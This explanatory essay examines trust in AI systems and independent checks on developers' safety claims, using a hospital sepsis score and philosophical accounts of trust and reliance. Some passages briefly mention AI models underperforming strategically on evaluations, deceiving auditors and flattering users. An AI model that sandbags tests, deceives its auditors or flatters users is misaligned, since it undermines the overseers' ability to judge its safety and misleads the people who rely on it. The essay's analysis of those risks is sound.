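# Trust in AI Systems and Independent Checks on Developers' Assurances

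## What is being trusted when someone relies on an AI system?

People use AI systems, and are affected by decisions those systems shape, without being able to inspect the systems. Most of what they know about a system's safety comes from the company that built it or the organisation that runs it. An old principle, rooted in experimental science and arms control, holds that someone with no stake in the answer should check such claims. How far the principle applies to AI depends on what people are taking on trust, which a hospital ward can illustrate.

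### A risk score on a hospital ward

Many hospitals run software that estimates each inpatient's risk of getting worse, for instance by developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software computes a score from readings in the patient's electronic record and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a threshold. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals that 70% use AI to predict how inpatients will fare. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from the company that supplies their records system, 68% got some from another outside firm, and 55% built some themselves.

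When the software does not flag a patient, the doctor sees no alert and goes to another bed first. The patient is relying on the doctor, and the doctor on the software. The doctor uses the software because the hospital installed it, and the hospital installed it largely because the developer reported that it works. If the records company has built a feature on another firm's general-purpose model, it also relies on that firm's account of the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of the downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too.

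Confidence does not add up along such a chain. If the doctor trusts the tool because the hospital does, and the hospital trusts it because of the vendor's sales material, the patient has only one piece of evidence, but may count the doctor, the hospital and the vendor as three separate endorsements.

A hospital can rely less on others' assurances about an AI tool by testing it on its own patients. ONC, the US federal office that certifies health-records software, found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 reported evaluating at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% reported evaluating all or most of them. The figures for bias were 74% and 57%. These figures come from a survey typically answered by a hospital's chief information officer, so they are assurances too, and they are little guide to how thorough the evaluations were. Some hospitals may skip serious testing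 because of cost, a lack of technical staff or a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Local testing was more common in hospitals with high operating margins and in those belonging to larger systems, so hospitals with fewer resources to check a tool tend to rely more on its vendor.

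For a short time, US rules gave all of them more information. A rule that ONC finalised in late 2023 required developers of certified records software to disclose 31 "source attributes" of each AI tool, which are standard facts about how they built, validated and maintained it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them the intended use, out-of-scope uses and a description of the training and test data. A new rule, effective December 28, 2026, ends that duty and another to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC states in its *HTI-5 Final Rule* that the aim is to cut developers' compliance costs. The American Hospital Association had asked the agency to keep the disclosures, as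 TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reported.

This is a loss for hospitals, but a limited one, because a source attribute was a developer's statement about its own product. The attribute could help doctors avoid using the score on the wrong patients, and it gave hospitals more claims to test, but it did not establish that any of those claims were true.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

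Relying on an AI system means acting on its output, or on a claim about the system, without verifying it oneself. For example, a doctor may rely on a system's score, while the hospital relies on the vendor's claim about that score. Trust is an attitude that inclines someone to rely on something despite being vulnerable if it fails. Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires more than expecting the thing to perform.

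People can easily rely on a system without trusting it. A doctor who thinks poorly of the score may still rely on it because the ward plans its rounds based on the alerts. A patient who has never heard of the software has no attitude towards it, but it still affects how soon help arrives.

A system or organisation is trustworthy if it has the properties that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. An accurate score is trustworthy even if nurses ignore it, and a vendor with a good sales team can persuade people to trust an untrustworthy system. Polls that track public trust in AI therefore don't directly measure whether the systems deserve it.

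The developer is the organisation that builds or trains an AI system, and the operator is the organisation that puts it to use. Here the records company is the developer and the hospital is the operator, although a hospital that builds its own model is both. An assurance is a statement by either of them that its system or conduct is safe.

An independent check is an evaluation, verification or audit by a party with no stake in the result. Evaluation measures or analyses a system's properties, verification establishes whether a specific claim is true, and an audit systematically examines evidence and ends in a stated conclusion. A hospital's test of a tool it has bought falls slightly short of being independent, because the hospital has spent money on the tool and would like it to work. But the hospital also bears some of the consequences when the tool misses a patient, so its test is much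 more trustworthy than the vendor's word.

Users of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, are usually in a worse position than the hospital. Kahn (2026) reported in January, in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that consumers, businesses and governments had to trust what AI companies said about their own safety tests, some of which the companies ran with outside help. Miles Brundage, the former policy chief, compared AI systems with vacuum cleaners, whose batteries independent laboratories test for fire risk. Brundage had just founded an institute to promote AI audits, so he was arguing for his own cause. Still, he and his co-authors describe a real difficulty. A company knows its own system but has a conflict of interest, and outsiders who may be free of that conflict often lack the access they need to assess the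 risk.

### Five kinds of assurance

"The system is safe" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another. The table sorts assurances into five kinds, with invented statements about the hospital's risk score as examples.

| What the assurance concerns | What the developer might state | Can a user test it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | "The score catches 80% of patients who go on to develop sepsis." | Largely, with enough cases whose outcome the user knows |
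| How the system behaves | "Patients with the same readings get the same score, whoever insures them." | In part, by trying matched cases; rare failures will escape |
| Whether its safeguards work | "If the laboratory feed fails, the software withholds the score and shows a warning." | Only in one direction: a user can catch a failure but cannot rule one out |
| What procedures the company followed | "We tested the score on patients whose records played no part in its training." | No; the evidence is in the company's files |
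| What the company promises to do | "We will tell customers before we change the model." | No; at most, a user may notice a breach later |

How well users can check an AI system's accuracy depends largely on how many cases they see. Suppose that 2% of patients develop sepsis. A doctor who sees 200 patients will meet about four cases. A warning score that catches only half of all cases will still catch at least three of those four about 31% of the time, so the doctor can hardly tell it from one that catches 80%. A hospital with 20,000 admissions has about 400 cases, enough to make the difference clear. But once the tool is in use, even the hospital has trouble measuring its accuracy, because a doctor who acts on a warning may prevent the illness that would have confirmed it.

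Claims about what a system cannot do are harder to test than claims about what it can do, because one success is enough to show that it can. The reassuring claim about a general-purpose model is often that it cannot do something, such as help a novice make a weapon. A tester who fails to get such help may only have tested badly. Brundage and colleagues add that systems become more likely to underperform strategically as they grow more capable.

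Checking an AI system's behaviour takes many trials. To reach the usual 95% confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than one in a hundred uses, a user needs about 300 trials without seeing it. A hospital could run that many, but other users would find it tedious. The result may also go out of date, because AI companies change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

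Developers may also have good reason to withhold details about their safeguards. A company that published exactly which weapons-related requests its filters look for would help people get past them. When such details are withheld, outside users do not know what a safeguard is meant to stop, let alone whether it does.

Procedures and promises concern the company, and querying the product gives at best indirect evidence about either. Both matter because other assurances depend on them. The 80% in the table means little if the developer measured it on the same patients it used for training, since a model can do well on cases it has already seen and badly on new ones. A hospital that cannot check the procedure can instead measure the score's accuracy on its own patients. It has no equivalent test for a promise, whose value depends on the company's record and on what happens if the company breaks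 it. A promise in a purchase contract, which a hospital can enforce, is therefore worth more than the same words on a website. Contracts matter more now that ONC has cut its certification rules. Commenters on the proposal had warned that hospitals and doctors would have to verify capabilities themselves and negotiate to keep them, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

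### The principle in three strengths

People who urge others not to take a developer's word for it may mean any of three things:

1. Where the stakes are high, an assurance is never sufficient.
2. An assurance adds little unless someone checks it.
3. People should treat whoever gives the assurance as possibly deceptive.

The claim that an assurance is never sufficient for high stakes is about action. A developer's word may be good evidence and still not be enough to risk lives on. A hospital could believe that its supplier is honest and that the supplier's figures are informative, yet refuse to switch on a sepsis alert before a local trial. Because the claim is that an assurance is "never" sufficient, it would be refuted by a single high-stakes case in which relying on an unchecked assurance is the right decision, perhaps because a check would take longer than the patient has.

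The claim that an unchecked assurance adds little evidence, whether the stakes are high or low, rests on the idea that a careless developer can issue the same statement as a careful one. Brundage and colleagues make a version of this point about markets, noting that responsible firms spend more on safety than less cautious ones, which can still make similar claims. The argument would fail wherever lawsuits or lost customers made false statements so expensive that careless firms kept silent.

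A checker who worries only about honest mistakes can accept the company's files and redo the analysis, but one who worries about deceit has to ask whether the files are complete and whether the model being tested is the one customers get. Checking for deceit is expensive. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, the most demanding of which aim to rule out deception, and they judge the top two not yet feasible. Much of their case for outside checks rests on groupthink and on the pressure safety teams face to sign off in time for a launch, neither of which requires deceit.

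Later sections test each of these claims.

### Two mottoes

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, took *Nullius in verba* as its motto in its first charter of 1662. It translates the phrase as "take nobody's word for it" and explains it as a resolve to withstand the domination of authority and to verify statements by experiment. Greg Dawes points out on a University of Otago blog that "Nothing in words", a version found in popular histories, is a mistranslation. The words come from a line in which Horace declines to swear by the words of any master. Wiktionary's entry *nullius in verba* quotes an 1892 article that traces the motto to that line and credits the diarist John Evelyn with suggesting it.

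The motto's origin matters because a master can be sincere and still wrong. The motto is a warning against deference, so it supports the view that an unchecked assurance adds little, but gives hardly any support to the view that the person giving the assurance may be lying.

The Fellows did not each check everything either. Paulson (2026), in *Nullius in verba*, observes that the motto, read literally, makes the Society look hypocritical for holding lectures and publishing journals. In the seventeenth century a Fellow could bring a new telescope to a meeting and demonstrate it, which is seldom possible in modern science. The Society made checking a job for particular people, and everyone else relied on them. By 1662 it had a Curator of Experiments, Robert Hooke, to oversee demonstrations, and from 1832 it sent papers to referees.

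"Trust, but verify" comes from a more suspicious setting, arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. Suzanne Massie taught Ronald Reagan the Russian proverb shortly before his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, according to the Wilson Center's *Reagan's Evolving Views of Russians and their Relevance Today*. Reagan used it again in Washington at the signing of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and Gorbachev replied, "You repeat that at every meeting" (Reagan, 1987, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). The treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and Reagan went on to describe how each side would verify the other's compliance, including with inspection teams living on each other's territory.

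These inspections existed because cheating was possible, so Reagan's use of the proverb is much closer to the claim about deception. The inspectors were also not independent in the sense defined above. Each team worked for a government with a large stake in the result, and its findings were credible at home because it had every reason to look hard for a violation.

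## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Philosophers disagree about whether a sepsis score that misses a patient can break anyone's trust, as a treaty partner can by cheating. If it cannot, a patient who trusts the score has misplaced that trust and should ask about the company that built it and the hospital that put it into use.

### Disappointment and betrayal

People can rely on someone they no longer trust. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the article by Annette Baier that set the terms of the modern debate, describes trust as reliance on another person's good will. Someone who trusts accepts that the other person could do harm but does not expect it. Baier gives the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they may count on newly appointed guards to scare poisoners off. They are then relying on other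 people's fear rather than their good will.

Trust also differs from reliance in that it can be betrayed. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them. A friend who passes on a secret betrays the person who told it. Most philosophers treat the possibility of betrayal as the sign that trust is present.

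Defining trust in terms of good will proved too narrow. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* recounts Onora O'Neill's objection that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any good will. Karen Jones described trust in 1996 as optimism about someone's good will, but later emphasized that a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to act. Katherine Hawley left motives out of her account, defining trust as believing that someone has made a commitment and relying on them to meet it. A surgeon who dislikes patients but does everything she has undertaken to do would be trustworthy by Hawley's definition but not by Baier's.

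The sepsis score seems to fail all of these tests, because it has no good will, does not know that anyone is counting on it, and has made no promises.

### The argument that nobody can trust an AI system

Two papers from 2020 turned this observation into a full argument: Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, and Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*. Both objected to guidelines for "trustworthy AI" that a European Commission expert group had published the year before. Their arguments overlap enough to combine:

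1. Trusting someone to do something is more than predicting that they will do it.
2. The extra element is either a belief about their motives or a view that they ought to do it and would be to blame for failing.
3. An AI system has no suitable motives, because nothing matters to it.
4. An AI system cannot bear an obligation, and it makes no sense to blame one.
5. People can therefore rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

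Hatherley supports the first premise with the example of a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday. The burglar relies on her to do so again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. Ryan borrows the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him while the sanctions last. Ryan adds that people sometimes make peace with those who have broken their word before, so trust can also go beyond what one would predict from someone's record.

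On motives, Ryan argues that a system programmed to react as a caring person would still feel nothing about the person depending on it. On blame, Hatherley asks what would happen if an AI system's wrong diagnosis led to an avoidable death. People would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that a carmaker could not avoid responsibility for a crash by saying the car made its own decisions, and that companies are already held responsible for the products they sell. This is convincing for a risk score, because a company chose to build it and a hospital chose to install it.

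The second premise is the weak one. Ryan and Hatherley start from accounts of trust between people, so it is unsurprising that they find machines do not fit them. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply to Hatherley that we need not assume trust in medical AI works like trust between humans. Another reply, *Medical AI* (2024), points to at least one account of trust between agents on which medical AI can be trustworthy. It also denies that trust by itself creates obligations. Hatherley partly concedes this, granting that trusting a dermatologist friend to take out your wisdom teeth does not oblige the friend to do it.

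*Medical AI* also argues that the dispute matters little, because people mostly care about whether medical AI is reliable. That is nearly right for a doctor deciding whether to switch on an alert, but Ryan and Hatherley were concerned with other consequences. Hatherley expects that if AI systems come to outperform clinicians, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend less on a person who owes them care and more on software, which has no such duty. Ryan worries that calling the software trustworthy lets its makers escape responsibility. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, also sides with the sceptics, arguing that trust has a specific function that is missing between people and AI systems.

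### Trust as ceasing to question

Nguyen agrees that betrayal is the mark of trust, but argues that things other than people can betray us. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and people who have lived through earthquakes write that the ground betrayed them. Earthquake survivors still have to rely on the ground, so they must have lost something other than reliance. Nguyen thinks they have lost the ability to walk without thinking about it. On this account, to trust X to do P is "to have an attitude of not questioning that X will P".

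Someone who trusts a rope tends to accept immediately that it will hold and to dismiss doubts about accepting this, although strong enough evidence will still make them reconsider. Nobody has the attention to check everything, and a novice climber who keeps going over the reasons the rope is safe has little left for the climb. Nguyen compares people's reaction when a trusted thing fails to what they feel when their memory starts to go, because they had made the thing part of how they think and act.

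A doctor can trust a sepsis score in this sense. When Nguyen's phone calendar gives no alert, he assumes he has nowhere to be, and a busy doctor may likewise assume that a patient is fine when the score gives no alert. On Nguyen's account, a hospital can also check a tool that its staff trust. He imagines a researcher who studies how memory fails but still trusts her own, because she acts on her memories without questioning them. Similarly, a hospital could review the score's misses every quarter while its nurses respond to each alert without questioning it.

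But Nguyen describes the doctor's state of mind, which can be the same whether the score is good or bad. If a doctor stops questioning a poor tool, the habit of dismissing doubts will make its failures harder to notice. Nguyen's account also doesn't refute Ryan and Hatherley, because he offers it as a second form of trust alongside trust in people. They could accept everything he writes about ropes and call it unquestioning reliance, so to that extent the disagreement is about the word "trust".

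### Trustworthiness as doing a job

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, begin by asking what would make the tool worthy of trust. They object that accounts based on good will are too centred on humans. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer could be yes or no, even though everyone agrees the car has no good will.

They propose instead that people are trustworthy to the extent that they are disposed to meet their obligations, and that an AI system gets its obligations from its functions. One kind of function comes from what the designers intended. Another kind, which philosophers call etiological, comes from history. Hearts exist today because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, so a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. Likewise, knives are still around because they cut.

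Simion and Kelp argue that when an AI system's design and history conflict, its history determines whether it is trustworthy. They imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise ordinary tumours. It works exactly as its makers planned, but they judge it untrustworthy because such systems exist to find tumours. The example is also a problem for extending Hawley's account to machines. If a machine's commitments are whatever its designers planned for it to do, this system meets all of its commitments even though it cannot recognise ordinary tumours.

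This account fits the hospital example well. If the vendor built the sepsis score to skip patients from nursing homes because their records are untidy, the score would meet its specification, but doctors would still be right to call it untrustworthy. Simion and Kelp also allow for degrees of trustworthiness, with a threshold that depends on who is asking and why, so a patient and a hospital manager may judge the same score by different standards.

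Simion and Kelp's account is hard to apply to commercial products because it is hard to find out what keeps them in existence. A hospital may keep a sepsis score because it detects sepsis, or because it came with the records system and nobody has removed it. A chatbot may survive because its answers are good or because its users enjoy flattery. If a product's obligations depend on why it survives, a chatbot that survives through flattery meets its obligations by flattering users. Simion and Kelp could reply that a function has to come from a real benefit, but someone would then have to decide which benefits count, and could not do so from the product's history.

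Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, finds Simion and Kelp's account elegant for diagnostic systems, whose function is to represent something correctly, but doubts that it extends straightforwardly to systems with other functions. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) instead calls for the technology to be reliable and for the people and organisations around it to be trustworthy. This division is clearer for the hospital because it separates the score's accuracy from the vendor's conduct.

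### Reliable processes and stated contracts

A doctor still needs some way of knowing that the score is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it is calculated. Doctors prescribed aspirin, with good reason, for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a similar position on computer simulations, many of which involve too many steps for a person to follow. They argue that people are justified in trusting a simulation's results if it is a reliable process, meaning one that usually gives correct results. They call this computational reliabilism.

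Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a process is reliable. Engineers can test the code and compare its results with the world, check whether the results hold up when the assumptions vary, look at the record of past successes and failures, and draw on the knowledge of experts in the field. Durán later extended the position to algorithms in general, opposing people who want to justify an algorithm's results by exposing its inner workings. Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* and found that a reliable algorithm still leaves ethical questions open, including who is responsible for a decision.

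A hospital that tests a score on its own patients is already behaving like a computational reliabilist. But a process is reliable only for a particular task and group of people. Suppose a score catches 320 of a hospital's 400 sepsis cases, or 80%. If 40 of those cases are transplant patients, the score might catch only 12 of them and 308 of the other 360. A doctor who knows the overall figure has good grounds for relying on the score unless her patient has had a transplant, because the score misses 70% of sepsis cases in that group. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory that justifies a belief by the reliability of the process behind it.

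Computational reliabilism also requires someone to have the evidence. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on Durán and Formanek, argues that people responsible for a system cannot simply assume its results are correct, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. A patient has no results from tests of the system, and a small hospital may have only the vendor's. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, Koskinen doubts that existing accounts, including Durán and Formanek's, explain how scientists can depend on one another's work when it involves opaque AI.

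In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) deal with part of this by requiring people to state what they trust a system to do. They call the statement a contract, though it need not be a legal one. "The score catches 80% of sepsis cases" and "the score catches 80% of sepsis cases among transplant patients" are different contracts, and a doctor might reasonably trust the score to meet the first but not the second. On this account, a person trusts a system when they expect the contract to hold and are vulnerable if it does not.

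They call such trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One test is to imagine making the system worse and ask whether the trust would fall. A doctor who trusts the score because of the vendor's brochure has unwarranted trust, even if the score is excellent, because the brochure would look the same if the score were poor. A hospital that counts the score's misses every quarter, and would switch it off if they rose, has warranted trust. So does a doctor who has never seen the figures but relies on the hospital to act on them. Not everyone who depends on a tool has to inspect it, as long as one of them would notice a change and the others would hear about it.

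Ryan would presumably call this the rational account of trust under another name, and therefore an account of reliance, not trust. But it is the most useful of these accounts for someone deciding whether to act on a company's word, because it focuses on where their confidence came from.

### Systems that converse and act

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. Today's chatbots and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are much less narrow than a system that calculates risk scores, and are harder for both sides of the debate to account for.

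Stated contracts work less well for AI agents. Baier observes that trusting people usually means giving them some discretion over how to look after something. She imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. He may mean well, but he has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, and most people would know that without being told. A sepsis score has no such discretion, but an AI agent asked to tidy a mailbox has to decide what to delete, and no contract could list everything it should leave alone.

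Conversational systems also come closer to meeting the philosophers' conditions, at least on the surface. A chatbot's answer may change if a user says that a child's life depends on it, which looks like treating the user's dependence as a reason. Ryan's point about programmed reactions is a good reply to Jones's earlier account, which requires the trusted party to be moved, but a weaker reply to her later account, which refers to reasons and not to feelings. A chatbot's statements about its own motives are weak evidence either way, because a model trained on human writing would produce them whether or not it had motives.

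An agent may also write that it will file a form by Friday, which looks like one of Hawley's commitments. At least one tribunal has had to decide whose commitment such a statement is. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, which is the result Ryan would want.

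If a future system had motives and was capable of good will, it would presumably also be capable of ill will, and could betray people as well as disappoint them. A system that qualified for trust in Baier's sense would therefore need closer checking than a risk score does.

### Trust in the company

If Ryan and Hatherley are right, a patient who trusts the sepsis score is at best trusting the people behind it. Hatherley deliberately sets aside trust in institutions. Ryan accepts that people can trust organisations, though he reports a dispute about whether this trust is in the organisation itself or the individuals in it.

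Hawley's account is the easiest to apply to a company, because it depends on whether a vendor keeps the commitments in its contracts and published policies, not on what the company feels. But Simion and Kelp point out that on Hawley's view one way to be trustworthy is to avoid commitments, and they find this implausible for a self-driving car that will not commit to going anywhere. It is just as implausible for a vendor, since a company that promised its customers nothing would have no commitments to break.

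Baier finds some good will even in a shopkeeper. His customers rely on his concern for profits to make him guard against poisoners, but they may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while that does not conflict with his profits. The same limit probably applies to a software vendor's good will, which patients need most when safety costs money.

A vendor that tests its software only because it fears lawsuits is like Potter's employer. Its motive hardly matters to the patient while a regulator, a court or a customer is likely to discover bad conduct. The motive does matter when discovery is unlikely, as with a rare failure that nobody would trace back to the software, or an awkward test result in a file that no customer will see. Independent checks make discovery more likely, so users depend less on the company's motives, but they still depend on them to some extent because no checker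 sees everything a company does.

Trusting the company also cannot replace testing the tool. Some philosophers hold that people who feel betrayed by a device are really blaming its makers. Nguyen answers with the example of a climber deciding whether to use an old rope. The climber wants to know whether this rope will still hold after years of falls, and the manufacturer's intentions cannot settle that. A hospital can have the same problem with a score from an honest and careful vendor. If the hospital's laboratory replaces its equipment and the readings shift, the score may start to miss patients even though the vendor has done nothing wrong.

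## When is reliance on an AI system well calibrated?

Reliance on an AI system is well calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right in the case at hand. For example, a hospital that has replaced its laboratory equipment has reason to rely less on its AI sepsis score until someone has tested the score on the new readings. If the test goes well, the hospital can rely on the score as before. Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The same doctor can make both errors with the same tool, so telling doctors to trust AI more, or less, tends to reduce one error and increase the other.

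### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Psychologists studied overreliance and underreliance on automation in cockpits and control rooms long before hospitals bought predictive AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how the change will affect the people still working on it.

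*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley blame many of them on designers who choose an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose, as before, that 400 of a hospital's 20,000 patients develop sepsis and the score flags 320 of them. If it also flags 10% of the other 19,600 patients, staff get 1,960 false alerts, and only 14% of all alerts are correct. If the vendor lowers the threshold so that the score flags 360 of the sepsis cases but also 20% of the other patients, only about 8% of alerts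 are correct.

Nurses who learn that most alerts are false may start ignoring all of them. This is probably a mistake, because a flagged patient's 14% chance of developing sepsis is still seven times the average patient's, and missing a case does far more harm than an unnecessary trip to the bedside. But the nurses are not the only ones to blame. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, as when a manager installs a noisy alarm on a ward with too few staff to answer it.

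### How closely trust follows capability

Lee and See explain misuse and disuse partly through trust, which they treat as an attitude people can have towards machines as well as each other. Ryan and Hatherley would say this attitude is something less than trust. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but they think it embodies those of its designers.

In their model, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance unless something prevents it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. This is one reason people's reported trust in a system only roughly predicts what they will do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much they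 followed its advice.

Lee and See describe the match between trust and a machine's capabilities in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity:

- **Calibration** is how well the level of trust corresponds to what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them can lead to disuse.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Imagine a doctor who uses one score that catches 90% of cases and another that catches 50%, and who expects each to catch 70%. The doctor is right on average but cannot tell the good score from the poor one.
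- **Specificity** is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, a doctor might accept a chatbot's summary of a patient's notes but recalculate any dose it suggests. With high temporal specificity, the doctor would also become more careful after the developer changed the model.

Adjusting reliance to each case requires all of these, so it is harder for a user than getting the overall level of trust right.

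Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that trust should rest on. Performance information describes what the machine does and has done, such as how many cases a sepsis score caught last quarter. Process information describes how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose information describes why the designers built it, and so whether they intended its present use. A score built for adults might have an excellent record on adult wards, but a doctor who knew its purpose would have reason not to use it on children.

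According to Lee and See, trust that rests on only one of performance, process and purpose is fragile. The disclosures that ONC is dropping covered all three. A hospital can replace some of the performance information by testing the tool, but it will usually have to ask the vendor about process and purpose.

Better information does not guarantee better calibration, because people do not form trust by analysis alone. Lee and See argue that people also judge a machine by its reputation or by the category they put it in, and that feelings influence analysis more than analysis influences feelings. In one experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the delay. A vendor's reassurance could presumably have the same effect even if the product had not improved.

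### Why average accuracy is not enough

An overall accuracy figure can help someone decide how much to rely on an AI system, but not which of its recommendations to follow. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person making ten yes-or-no decisions with advice from a system that is right in seven of them. Suppose the person follows seven recommendations and rejects three. If the seven are the correct ones, all ten decisions will be right. If they include all three wrong recommendations and only four correct ones, only four decisions will be right.

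Rejecting some of an AI system's advice helps only if the person has some idea of which advice is bad. If the system is right 70% of the time, someone who always follows its advice will get seven out of ten decisions right on average. Someone who follows seven of the ten recommendations, chosen at random, will average only 5.8, even though they follow the advice as often as it is right.

Whether a person can tell when an AI system is likely to be wrong depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no detectable pattern. If all of a system's errors are random, a person will get the most decisions right by always following the system if it is better than they are on average, and never following it if it is worse. If some errors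 are systematic, a person who knows the pattern can do better with the system than either would alone.

The sepsis score makes systematic errors with transplant patients, so a vendor that reports only the overall 80% is truthful but omits information the doctor needs. Doctors also need to know how good their own judgment is. Advice that is right 60% of the time is worth following if the doctor would be right 50% of the time, but not if the doctor would be right 90% of the time.

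### Two measures of reliance

Researchers often measure reliance by counting how often people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this counts mere agreement as reliance. If a doctor diagnoses a patient with sepsis and a score also indicates sepsis, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the score.

They solve this by having people decide first without help, then see the AI system's advice, and then make a final decision. They set aside the cases where the person and the system agreed at the start and use the rest for two measures:

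- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI system's answer, out of those where the person began wrong and the system was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person held firm, out of those where the person began right and the system was wrong.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system judge 100 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer.

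| Who was right at the start | Cases | What the doctor did | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | Kept the shared answer | 45 |
| Neither | 10 | Kept the shared answer | 0 |
| Only the AI system | 30 | Switched in 21 | 21 |
| Only the doctor | 15 | Held firm in 9 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | | 75 |

Relative AI reliance is 21 out of 30, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 9 out of 15, or 0.60. The doctor alone would have got 60 cases right, and the AI system alone would have got 75. Perfect reliance would have given 90, because both were wrong on the other 10.

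The older method would find that the doctor accepted 66 of the system's 75 correct answers, or 88%, but in 45 of those 66 cases the doctor already had the same answer. It would also find that the doctor rejected only 9 of the 25 wrong answers, or 36%, which is too harsh because in 10 of those cases the doctor's own answer was no better.

The AI system's advice raised the doctor's score from 60 to 75, the same score the system gets alone. The nine cases the doctor saved by holding firm offset the nine lost by failing to switch. There are twice as many cases where only the system is right as cases where only the doctor is right, so each percentage point of relative AI reliance raises the score twice as much here as a point of relative self-reliance. If the doctor had switched in only half of the 30 cases where only the system was right, even perfect self-reliance would only have matched the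 system's score.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This doctor fails that standard but would meet it with one more correct decision. A single threshold is a crude way to judge reliance, and the two measures give more detail about what went wrong.

A single score for appropriate reliance can also improve just because people follow more advice, if most of that advice is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2 to 4 percentage points, but they changed how often people followed the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately can show a trade-off that a single score hides. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that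 included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

Researchers have not settled on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three competing views of appropriate reliance. Twenty of the studies tested novices, but *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) applies the two measures to doctors.

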